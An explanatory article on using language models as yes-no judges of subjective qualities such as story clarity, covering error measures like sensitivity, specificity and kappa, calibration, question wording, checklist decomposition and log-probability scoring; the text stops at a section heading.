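# Using a language model as a yes-no judge of subjective quality, and how far its scores can be trusted

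## What a yes-no judge does and how its errors are counted

A yes-no judge is a language model used to decide whether a text has a particular quality. An evaluator gives the model the text and a fixed question, such as "Is this story easy to follow?", and records the answer as a pass or a fail. The broader practice of having models grade work is called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. It is most useful when models also write the texts, as when an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) produces them, because agents write much faster than people can read.

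A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) describe large language models as typically having billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program, and as having learned from enormous collections of text. Such models can often do an unfamiliar task from written instructions alone, so an evaluator can set up a judge by writing a question. A judge that replies "yes" may have given that word a probability of 0.95 or of 0.51.

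Much of what agents produce needs no model judge, because a program can run the code, compare an answer with a key or check that a file exists. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that do professional work, lists such checks under rule-based evaluation and assigns to model judges the qualities that "resist formalization", such as clarity. Clarity has no answer key, since two clear stories on the same premise may not share a sentence. A program can measure sentence length, but a story in short sentences still confuses readers if they cannot tell which of two brothers is speaking. Engagement is even harder to define, because it depends on what a reader feels.

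Older automatic metrics tried to avoid this problem by counting the words a text shares with a reference text. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such metrics do poorly on story generation. Matching wording can fail even on plain facts. *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024), an OpenAI guide for developers, gives the hypothetical example of a customer-service bot that tells a shopper about a 30-day return period but leaves out the words "of purchase". A program that counts differing characters marks the reply wrong, though most people would probably accept it.

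### One text or two, a rating or a yes

An evaluator can show a judge two texts and ask which is better, or show it one text and ask how good it is. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models and people agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. But a comparison only ranks the texts, and both stories in a pair could be muddled. An evaluator deciding whether each story is good enough to publish needs a separate judgement of each one.

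A model judging a single text usually gives either a rating, often from 1 to 5, or a yes-no answer. A rating keeps degrees of quality but leaves open what a 3 means. OpenAI's guide gives an example of the trouble this can cause. GPT-4o rated 270 made-up answers from 1 to 10, all of which deserved the lowest mark. It scored 95.35% on a measure where 100% would mean the lowest mark every time. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, the score fell to 92.10%, and the reasoning showed that the model was giving partial credit by its own criteria. The guide then replaces the scale with a choice among described categories.

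A yes-no question offers no middle option, but differences of degree remain in its wording (how easy is "easy to follow"?) and in the probability the model assigns to its answer.

### One story through the procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants a model to judge a 900-word story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. The evaluator puts the whole story into the prompt and adds, "Is this story easy to follow? Answer yes or no." The question covers a single quality, called the criterion, which here is clarity. If the evaluator also cares about engagement, they ask a second question and get a second verdict.

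The judge computes probabilities for the next token. Suppose it gives "yes" 0.72 and "no" 0.18, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. The evaluator converts these into a yes-score from 0 to 1, usually by dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no", which gives 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. If the pass mark, the lowest passing score, is 0.5, the lighthouse story passes. The judge's verdict, its final yes or no on one criterion for one text, is therefore yes.

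The judge sees only the prompt. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats this as the central weakness of ordinary model judges, which cannot collect missing evidence, and surveys newer ones that can. The restriction hardly matters when the judge is rating clarity, since a reader also has only the page, but it matters a great deal when the judge must decide whether an agent actually booked the flight it says it booked.

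### From trained evaluators to prompted models

UniEval is a clear early example of the yes-no format. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) built it to replace separate evaluators for each quality, and describe it in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*. They rewrote every quality as a question, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and trained one model, a version of Google's T5, to answer all of them. Human ratings on the necessary scale were too expensive, so they made their own training examples. A reference summary served as a "yes", and a damaged version of it served as a "no". They swapped in a sentence from a similar summary to spoil coherence, and repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words to spoil fluency. They made 30,000 examples for each quality.

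On summaries, UniEval's scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.474 with human ratings, compared with 0.385 for the best earlier evaluator of its type. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The yes-no format also made new criteria easy to add. When Zhong and colleagues asked UniEval whether replies in a dialogue were understandable, a quality it had not been trained to judge, its scores had a correlation of 0.468 with human ratings.

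Within a year, special training had begun to look unnecessary. Chiang and Lee asked three English teachers and four general-purpose models the same questions about 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Two of the models showed no clear preference for the human stories. The other two, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human stories higher on grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance, as the teachers did. *G-Eval* (Liu, 2023) then reported that a prompted GPT-4's ratings of summaries had a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, above UniEval's average on that task. All of these models are now long out of date, but their results made it attractive to give a general-purpose model a written question, and that became the usual method.

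The method spread from chat to code, dialogue, security and the work of agents, according to *OmniStepBench* (2026). Yes-no verdicts suit agent evaluation because it often checks whether an answer was right or a task was done. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents remember their own earlier steps, reports accuracy as scored by a model judge, so each answer must count as right or wrong. *Work Agents* describes a benchmark, StartupBench, that runs a separate judge session for each requirement. This agreed with experts more often than one overall judgement did. Researchers have also begun to test the judges themselves. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) uses 1,106 agent runs that experts have marked as successes or failures, together with 15 automatic evaluators of those runs.

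Checks against human judgement have not kept pace with the use of model judges, though a figure now being cited overstates the neglect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) write in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that fewer than 8% of studies using a model judge explicitly validate it against human judgement. They cite Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Order in the Evaluation Court* is now titled *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG is natural language generation, or producing text by computer). Yang and colleagues used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, then narrowed these to 3,334 papers on the 30 most common generation tasks. Of these, 254 compared a model judge's results with human ones, which is 7.6% of all the papers on those tasks, whether or not they used a model judge.

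The 254 papers that explicitly compared a model judge with human raters make up 7.6% of all 3,334 papers, so "fewer than 8%" is true of papers on language generation as a whole. But most of those papers never used a model judge. The 254 make up 37.4% of the 679 that did, which is still poor. Even among the 433 papers that had both a model judge and human raters, 179 did not compare the two. The counts are approximate because a model extracted the data. When Yang and colleagues had people check 90 papers, the people and the model agreed on 88.9% of them about whether the paper contained such a comparison.

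### Counting the errors on 200 invented stories

To check a judge, an evaluator needs a labelled sample, which is a set of texts that both the judge and human raters have assessed. Each text has a human label, the yes or no that the evaluator assigns from the answers of one or more raters. In an invented example used throughout, an agent has written 200 stories. Human raters call 120 of them clear and 80 unclear. With its pass mark at 0.5, the judge passes 108 of the clear stories and 32 of the unclear ones.

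| Invented example, pass mark 0.5 | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans call the story clear | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Humans call the story unclear | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The 32 unclear stories that the judge passed are false passes, and the 12 clear stories that it failed are false fails. Calling these errors means choosing the human labels as the standard. Readers disagree about clarity, and different raters might have passed some of the 32.

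The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of stories on which judge and humans give the same answer: (108 + 48) / 200 = 0.78, or 78%. It treats both kinds of error alike. Two further measures keep them apart:

- Sensitivity is the share of texts humans call good that the judge passes: 108 / 120 = 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of texts humans call not good that the judge fails: 48 / 80 = 0.60.

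This judge recognises clear stories well but catches only three in five of the unclear ones. Of the 140 stories it passes, 32 (23%) are false passes. Its pass rate is also too high: it passes 70% of the 200 stories, while the true pass rate, the share that human raters would pass, is 60% (120 stories). The gap of ten percentage points arises because the judge makes 20 more false passes than false fails. A correct pass rate would not show that the individual verdicts were correct, because a judge that made 12 errors of each kind would have exactly the right pass rate with 24 verdicts wrong.

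Raw agreement can also hide a difference in the other direction. A second invented judge might pass 80 of the clear stories and only 4 of the unclear ones. It too would agree with the humans on 156 of the 200 stories, but it would report a pass rate of 42%.

Real judges differ in the direction of their errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models mark 600 answers to hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, under 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort. Accuracy varied little, from 92.7% to 98.3%. They also measured leniency, the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. On the 124 answers where at least 90% of the combinations agreed, but not all, three models had a leniency of 0%, meaning they erred only by being too strict, while Gemini 3.7 Flash had a leniency of 100%, meaning it erred only by being too generous. This difference is a more useful finding than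 the accuracy figures, which deserve some suspicion because the "correct" verdict for 553 of the 600 answers was whatever the large majority of these same judges had chosen. The judges were also given the right answer, which a judge of clarity never has.

Agreement of 78% also sounds better than it is, since a judge could reach a fair figure without reading anything. If this one had handed out its 140 passes and 60 fails blindly, it would still have agreed with the humans on many stories by luck. The expected share is the chance that both say yes plus the chance that both say no:

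chance agreement = (0.70 × 0.60) + (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54

Kappa, in full Cohen's kappa, measures how far the actual agreement exceeds that level, as a fraction of the most it could exceed it by:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means perfect agreement, so the judge is about halfway between the two. A judge that passed all 200 stories would agree with the humans 60% of the time, with a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a kappa of 0.

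Whether 0.52 is good depends on how well people do at the same task. Yang and colleagues had pairs of researchers read papers and note which quality, if any, the text tied to each metric. The pairs agreed 77.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49, very close to the invented judge's 0.52. They only had to identify what a paper states, so two readers of fiction might well agree less.

### Good ranking, bad calibration

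The yes-scores behind the verdicts can be checked separately for calibration. A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often humans say yes, so that humans say yes to about 80% of the texts it scores near 0.8. The lighthouse story's 0.80 means "four chances in five that readers find this clear" only if the judge is calibrated. The procedure doesn't guarantee that, because the score only measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no".

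A judge can put texts in the right order and still be badly calibrated. Suppose another judge scores the same 200 invented stories, giving every clear story 0.40 and every unclear story 0.20. Its ranking is perfect because every clear story scores above every unclear one, but its calibration is poor because humans call 100% of the stories at 0.40 clear. A pass mark of 0.5 would fail the entire batch, although a mark of 0.3 would make every verdict correct. Conversely, a judge that gives all 200 stories a score of 0.60 is calibrated on this batch, because 60% of them are clear, but it cannot tell one story from another.

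Some scores cannot be calibrated in this sense. To measure engagement in dialogue, Zhong and colleagues added up UniEval's yes-scores for each sentence, so the total has no upper limit. The total can rank replies, but it is not a probability.

The ratings that Chiang and Lee collected, on a scale from 1 to 5, show that real judges can also agree on order while differing in level. For how well the sentences fit together, the teachers gave the human stories an average of 4.29 and the GPT-2 stories 3.19. The averages from text-davinci-003 were 4.54 and 4.26, and those from ChatGPT were 3.55 and 2.48. All three rated the human stories higher, but a pass mark of 4 would give three different results. Only the human stories would pass by the teachers' averages, both groups by text-davinci-003's, and neither by ChatGPT's. Chiang and Lee conclude that comparisons remain meaningful as long as the same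 evaluator rates every system. That holds for deciding which system writes better, but it doesn't support a fixed pass mark, which depends on the level of the scores and can change its meaning completely when one judge replaces another.

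## Wording the question and choosing the answer options

The question "Is this story engaging?" doesn't specify who the reader is or how engaging the story must be to get a yes, so the judge and each human rater may interpret it differently. A former sailor may keep reading a story about a lighthouse for its detail, while a twelve-year-old gives up on the first page. Some of the disagreement between a judge and human raters is therefore about what the question means, and an evaluator can reduce that part by rewording the question.

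Researchers who use models to write or check criteria have put the requirements into their prompts. A prompt in *From Structure to Validity* (2026) requires each criterion to be specific and observable, answerable with yes or no from the text, likely to mean the same thing to different judges, and able to separate better responses from worse ones. The criterion should also be atomic, defined there as "containing exactly one independently fail-able requirement". *DecomposeRL* (2026), a paper on checking factual claims, has a similar checklist. A question fails if it covers several things at once or joins distinct ones with "and" or "or".

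### Rewriting one vague question

Suppose an evaluator starts with "Is this story engaging and well written?" Five changes make it much easier to answer:

1. Ask about one quality: "Is this story engaging?" A "no" to the original could have meant that the story was dull or that the prose was clumsy.
2. Name the reader: "Would an adult who reads short stories for pleasure find this story engaging?"
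3. Replace the label with a standard: "Would an adult who reads short stories for pleasure want to read this one to the end?"
4. Describe failure: "Answer no if this reader would probably give up or start skimming."
5. Settle the hard cases that are easy to foresee: "A slow opening is not a failure if the reader would keep going."

The finished question reads: "Would an adult who reads short stories for pleasure want to read this one to the end? Answer no if this reader would probably give up or start skimming. A slow opening is not a failure if the reader would keep going. Answer yes or no." Two people can still answer differently, but they are now more likely to be disagreeing about the story than about what the question means.

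The third change narrows the question from "engaging" to "want to read to the end", and people sometimes finish stories they don't enjoy. Any precise wording narrows the quality somehow, and it is better for the evaluator to choose how than to leave it to the judge. The judge also still has to predict a reader's reaction, which can't be observed in the text. An evaluator could instead ask whether the keeper's situation changes by the end of the story, which is easier to check, but many dull stories would pass.

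### How much the wording changes the verdicts

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often judges change their answers when only the wording of the instruction changes. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks. Each item came with two instructions meant to ask for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Models sometimes answer an identical prompt differently, so the researchers also ran each wording twice and subtracted:

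effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

If a hypothetical judge gives the same answer on 95% of repeats but only 85% of rewordings, the effect of rewording is −10 percentage points. This measures only stability, so a judge that is wrong in the same way under both wordings is not penalized.

Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the loss exceeded the threshold Bellibatlu and colleagues had set for practical importance. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. That task is also the closest of the four to judging the clarity of a story. An evaluator should therefore settle on one wording before setting a pass mark, and treat even a harmless-looking edit as a change to the judge.

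Reversing a question, for example from "Is this story easy to follow?" to "Is this story hard to follow?", should swap the answers. Huang (2026) reports that models often fail this test, so a model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" does not reliably answer "no" to "do you oppose?" The reversed question alone can't show why, because the judgement and the answer word change together, and some models lean towards "no" whatever the question. An earlier version of JudgeSense contained one reversed instruction by mistake, which inflated the measured disagreement for every judge; the researchers withdrew it. It is safest to word every question so that "yes" means the text is good.

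Longer instructions can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes while barely changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judge designs on exam answers, using three levels of prompt detail that ranged from a minimal instruction to a long prompt with classification principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly differed between the levels, but false passes made up 81.3% of the errors with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one. An accuracy of 96.5% on 600 answers leaves about 21 errors, so this is a drop from roughly 17 false passes to 11.

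The direction was the same for nine of the ten models. On average, changing the model shifted the false-pass share by 23.2 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for changing the level of prompt detail and 2.3 for changing the reasoning effort.

Such a shift can change the pass rate even when agreement with the human labels stays the same. The invented judge of 200 stories made 44 errors, of which 32 (73%) were false passes. Suppose a more detailed question still produces 44 errors, but 22 of each kind. Agreement stays at 78%, while the judge's pass rate falls from 70% to 60%. Someone watching only the pass rate might conclude that the agent had got worse at writing.

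Marking exam answers tests factual correctness, so the exam figures are only indirect evidence about judging clarity or engagement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had judges rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, which is closer to a subjective quality. More detailed prompts cut the average deviation from human ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Much of that improvement came from one awkward scale, which ran from −3 to 3. For sentiment, on which the human raters agreed more, prompt detail made almost no difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff generally advise keeping prompts minimal, which suits tasks where everyone already understands the question.

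Results from agent evaluation are mixed too. In *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), judges scored the sequences of software tools that agents chose to call. With one pairing of judge and agent, using a separate rubric for each measure instead of a free-form prompt improved the match with a reference by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a second pairing, the gain was smaller, and on hard tasks the rubrics made the match worse. Asking judges to reason step by step added at most 0.3 points.

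### Splitting a quality into several questions

If one question still covers too much, an evaluator can divide it. For the clarity of the lighthouse story, the parts might be:

- Can the reader always tell who is speaking?
- Can the reader tell when each scene takes place?
- Can the reader tell why the keeper answers the letter?

If the judge answers "yes" to two of three questions, the score is 2/3, and the question it answered "no" to shows what went wrong. This fraction differs from a yes-score, which is calculated from the judge's probabilities on a single question.

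*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a three-stage procedure. First, people choose the quality and divide it into parts; fluency, for example, becomes formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. When a model did this step instead, it often mixed up qualities, such as coherence and fluency. Second, people write a few starting questions, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?", and GPT-4o adds variations and more detailed versions. GPT-4o then removes questions that overlap, that don't test the chosen quality, or for which "yes" would not indicate better writing. Third, the judge answers all the questions, about 25 for each quality of a summary, and the score is the share of yeses.

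Lee and colleagues compared these checklists with G-Eval, the earlier method in which a model gives one overall rating. They ran both methods with the same 12 judges on two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval contains machine-written summaries rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Topical-Chat contains conversational replies rated for qualities including naturalness and engagingness. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, averaged over the qualities, for five of the judges and for all 12.

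| Judge | SummEval, one rating | SummEval, checklist | Topical-Chat, one rating | Topical-Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

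The checklist helped mainly the judges that did badly with a single rating. Those that already did well gained little, and Mistral-Small got worse on conversations. On a third collection, QAGS, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, checklists did better with 9 of the 12 judges.

Agreement between the judges improved much more. Measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters, it rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.05 to 0.67 among the three largest open models. This could matter more than a few hundredths of correlation to an evaluator who may have to replace the judge when a provider retires it.

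BinEval, a later method, also uses a model to break the judgment into questions. In *Ask, Don't Judge*, Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) give a model the instructions for the original task and a general prompt for writing questions. According to *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blog post on the method by NotesByLex, the model first lists the requirements in the instructions, then writes yes-no questions for each and groups them by quality. A judge answers each question separately, and the score for a quality is again the share of yes answers.

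With Claude as the judge, BinEval's scores on SummEval had an average Spearman correlation of 0.563 with human ratings. G-Eval reached 0.514 with GPT-4, but because the judges were different models, we can't attribute the whole difference to the questions. Lee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the judge the same. BinEval also had the best average on Topical-Chat among the methods its developers compared. On QAGS, it had an average Pearson correlation of 0.604, which measures how nearly two sets of scores lie on a straight line.

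Yes-no questions written by a language model need checking. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 yes-no criteria for 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, then used them to score 16 chat models. They removed 34.9% of the criteria, some because every model passed or every model failed. On others, the verdict changed between identical runs, or the two best models failed while the worst passed. With the remaining criteria, three judges put all 16 models in the same order. When the same judges gave one overall score from 1 to 10 instead, they agreed on only 7 of the 16 positions.

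Most of that improvement came before the filtering, when the judges agreed on 14 positions. But the filters worked partly by discarding criteria that contradicted the overall ranking, which makes agreement easier to reach. The comparison also didn't include human readers, and three judges can agree with one another but all differ from human readers.

### Whether the parts add up

A reader judges the clarity of the whole story, but a checklist covers only what its writer thought of. Lee and colleagues had three people answer the checklist for 20 summaries, and their totals had a correlation of 0.69 with the overall ratings that other people had given the same summaries. No model took part, so model error can't explain why the correlation was imperfect. Some of the disagreement may reflect the different raters, and 20 summaries is a small sample. Three large models' checklist totals had correlations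 of 0.72 to 0.73 with the people's checklist totals. The models matched the human checklist totals about as well as those totals matched the overall ratings, so a better judge would remove only part of the disagreement with the overall ratings.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows how a checklist can omit part of the quality being judged. In a conversation about rock concerts, a chatbot replies that it thinks it has heard that before and that it was really cool. Human raters gave this reply the top mark for naturalness, and it scored 0.88 on the checklist, with seven yeses out of eight. Lee and colleagues present this as a success because a single rating from the same judge was much lower. But the eight questions cover things like repetition, grammar, jargon and consistent tone. None is about whether a person would talk like that, so a stiff, correct reply could have scored just as well.

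Splitting a quality into yes-no questions seems to work worst for broad qualities. BinEval did better than a single rating on coherence, consistency and fluency, but worse on relevance. Relevance was also the only quality that did not improve when a model used the wrong answers to revise the prompts. NotesByLex suggests that a holistic judgement such as relevance can't be cleanly divided into independent checks. Engagement looks more like relevance than like spelling, since a story can have a vivid setting, a clear conflict and a surprising end and still bore its readers.

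*From Structure to Validity* sets a stricter condition for splitting a criterion into smaller questions. Together the questions must cover its meaning, and each must ask about a necessary aspect of it. Questions about fiction can easily fail the second requirement. For example, a story can withhold a speaker's name on purpose and still be easy to follow, so "Can the reader always tell who is speaking?" doesn't ask about a necessary aspect of clarity. The pass mark then determines whether a story must pass every question or only most of them. To test the split directly, the evaluator can ask people the whole question, "Is this story easy to follow?", and check whether the model's checklist answers predict theirs better than its answer to the whole question does. Neither CheckEval's nor BinEval's developers tested their method on stories, though other researchers have written a set of fourteen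 yes-no tests for short fiction.

### Two options or more

Practitioners often recommend offering only two answer options. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings*, from hamel.dev's FAQ on evaluating AI products, argues that a pass-fail choice makes people decide, while a scale lets them pick a middle value when they are unsure and leads to debates over whether something is a 3 or a 4. It recommends using several yes-no checks to track gradual progress.

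In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute nearly three-fifths of the extra wording sensitivity of coherence ratings to the five-point scale. A judge that moves from 4 to 5 under a new wording has changed its answer on that scale, though both ratings would probably count as a yes. When the researchers merged the five ratings into two groups, coherence was still the most sensitive of the four tasks, so something besides the scale, perhaps coherence itself, also contributes. But they merged ratings that judges had already given, which is not quite the same as asking a yes-no question.

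However, a yes-no answer loses information. A story that readers can barely follow and one that they follow easily both get a "yes", but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is improving needs to tell them apart. The loss matters even more when the verdict is also used as a training reward. A 900-word story can also easily be clear in the first half and muddled in the second. Lee and colleagues, who favour yes-no questions, concede that this problem makes the format less suitable as texts get longer.

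*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the best-known recent evidence for a longer scale, compared scales of 0-5, 0-10 and 0-100 but did not test a two-option scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on each scale. The intraclass correlation between the average student score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10. This measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly, and it falls if one set is consistently higher. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so even 0-5 allowed many more than six answers.

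The scale also mattered less than the task. On the 0-5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same, but 0.582 for the quality of summaries and 0.517 for open-ended answers. For open-ended answers the 0-10 scale did best, at 0.570, although each of these figures rests on only 25 items. The study suggests that the range of numbers offered affects how closely models match people, and that 0-5 is a sensible default for an evaluator who wants ratings. It doesn't provide evidence that 0-5 beats yes or no. However, Li and colleagues cite earlier research on human raters in which fine scales gave more consistent results than coarse or yes-no ones, which is a more direct argument against two options.

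The way an evaluator counts a middle option can change which judge looks best. In AgentJudgeBench, six judges gave each sequence of tool calls 0, 0.5 or 1 on four measures, and Verma and colleagues compared the results with scores computed by a program. Merging the middle verdict into yes or no produced a ranking of the judges with almost no relation to the original one (a rank correlation of 0.03). The exact figure deserves little weight, because with only six judges, often close together, small changes can rearrange the order.

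The middle verdict was also clearly defined in some parts of that benchmark. When scoring the inputs to a tool, for example, the program gave 0.5 to a call that had everything required plus something extra, whereas "half engaging" has no such definition. If a middle group is easy to describe, such as stories that are clear except for one confusing scene, an evaluator can offer it as a third option. With only two options, the evaluator should specify in the question which answer those stories get: "Answer no if even one scene would leave the reader unsure what happened."

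## Turning the answer into a score

Zhong and colleagues calculated the yes-score for UniEval in 2022 with a formula that evaluators still use:

yes-score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the judge's next token is "yes" or "no", given the story and the question. Dividing each by P(yes) + P(no) leaves out the probability of other tokens, so the shares for "yes" and "no" add up to 1.

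Most models have several tokens for the same answer. "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a space in front are separate tokens, and the model splits its probability among them. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) therefore add up the probabilities of all the variants of each answer before dividing.

Interfaces usually return the natural logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability, and the evaluator converts it back with the exponential function. For the invented lighthouse story, the judge might return these values:

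| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.386 | 0.68 |
| " yes" | −3.219 | 0.04 |
| "No" | −1.897 | 0.15 |
| " no" | −3.507 | 0.03 |

The two forms of "yes" add up to 0.72 and the two forms of "no" to 0.18, so the story's yes-score is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. An evaluator who counted only the capitalised forms would get 0.68 / 0.83 = 0.82. The difference matters only for a story close to the pass mark.

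Listing the variants of "yes" and "no" by hand is safest. Gulati and Wunder found that a loose rule for tokens beginning with "no" matched 765 entries in the vocabulary of one model, Gemma 3, including " not" and " November". In their tests, the loose rule still ranked answers almost exactly as well as an exact list, presumably because the model gave the stray tokens hardly any probability.

### Missing answers

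Many interfaces return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, often the top 20. If "yes" is listed and "no" isn't, the evaluator can still work out a narrow range for the score. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.97 and the last listed token has 0.0001. Then "no" can't have more than 0.0001, so the score is practically 1.

If both answers are missing, the score can't be calculated. Gulati and Wunder assigned 0.5 in such cases, which made up at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any of their six tests and none in four of them. But with a pass mark of 0.5, a story would pass even though the judge never answered. It is better to record the score as missing and ask again.

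A low total probability for "yes" and "no" is easier to overlook. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.08 and "no" has 0.02, while the other 0.90 goes to tokens such as "This" because the model was about to begin a sentence. The yes-score is again 0.80, but it uses only a tenth of the probability, and the sentence might have ended in either verdict. An evaluator can catch these cases by saving P(yes) + P(no) with every score.

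Some interfaces also let the user add a constant to a token's logit, the raw number from which the model computes the token's probability. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, added 50 to the logits of both permitted answers, and four open models then gave one of those answers on all 4,000 test queries. Adding the same amount to both logits guarantees a verdict without changing the score, because the ratio between the two answers' probabilities stays the same. It is still a warning if the two answers' total probability was low before the addition.

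The same setting helps when a service doesn't return probabilities. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) used language models to label moral values in texts, but had to leave DeepSeek-V3 out of the scoring because its official interface didn't fully support log-probabilities. In Plaud and colleagues' solution, an evaluator who wants to know whether a hidden score is at least 0.7 subtracts ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 from the logit for "yes". If the software always picks the most likely token, and each answer is a single token, the model then answers "yes" only when the original score was at least 0.7. The evaluator can test any other pass mark by changing the amount subtracted.

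### A preference for one answer symbol

Many prompts label the answers with letters, such as "A. True, B. False", and a model may favour one letter regardless of what it means. In September 2026, Plaud and colleagues measured this by asking four models true-or-false questions, then swapping the meanings of A and B. The swap changed the probability of "true" by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B. The change would have been zero if only the meaning mattered.

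These models are small and old, and the questions had factual answers, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model would judge clarity. But they show that the preference for one letter can be large and varies greatly between models. The preference distorts the scores of borderline texts most. Adding 1 to the logit of the favoured letter raises a score from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98.

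Plaud and colleagues randomised whether A meant "true" or "false" for each question, so that the preference wouldn't consistently favour either answer. This protects averages over many texts, but not the result for a single story. If a story scores 0.62 when A means yes and 0.42 when B does, whether it passes a threshold of 0.5 depends on chance. Asking both ways and averaging the scores gives 0.52 every time, but takes twice as many queries.

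Asking for "yes" or "no" instead of letters doesn't remove the bias towards "no" that some models have. That bias is harder to measure than a preference for one letter, because a prompt can't sensibly swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

### Other ways to get a score

An evaluator without access to the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times and use the share of yeses as the score. This requires a sampling temperature of 1, at which the software picks tokens at random according to the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so nearly every run gives the same answer. Even at 1, the share is a rough estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(p(1 − p) / n) for a true score p and n runs. If p = 0.80, the standard error is 0.13 with 10 runs and 0.05 with 64.

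The evaluator can also ask the judge to state a probability in its reply, such as "85%". This takes one call, but the software has to extract the number from the text, and Plaud and colleagues could not do so for about 5 to 7% of replies from Llama and Mistral. Stated probabilities can still be the better choice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), their average calibration error on 490 paired comparisons was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

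The newest option is a decision model, which takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns only a probability for each answer. According to *Beyond Ranking* (2026), the company TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026, and within weeks others began using such models to sort search results. Brom and Weigang (2026) formally define decision models in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. Their definition requires the probabilities for the listed answers to add up to 1, so no probability can go to other tokens. For a yes-no question, the probability of "yes" is therefore already a yes-score.

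TypeSafe promises that Jev's probabilities are calibrated and describes a special training method for this, but it hasn't published the details. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, tested whether special training is necessary. They gave ordinary open models the same questions with lettered answers and read the probabilities of the letters, much as one calculates a yes-score. On a measure that combines accuracy and calibration, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 without further training and 89.0 with it, while Jev scored 80.1. A decision model is a convenient way to get a yes-score, but an evaluator with access to token probabilities can get a very similar score from a general-purpose model.

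Calibration also differs between decision models. On paired comparisons, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.019 for Jev and 0.132 for its rival Clef. Some software alters the scores before returning them. The program that Geuter and colleagues released moves every yes-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. A story at 0.55 and one at 0.75 then get the same score, so pass marks of 0.6 and 0.7 have the same effect.

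### Reasoning before the verdict

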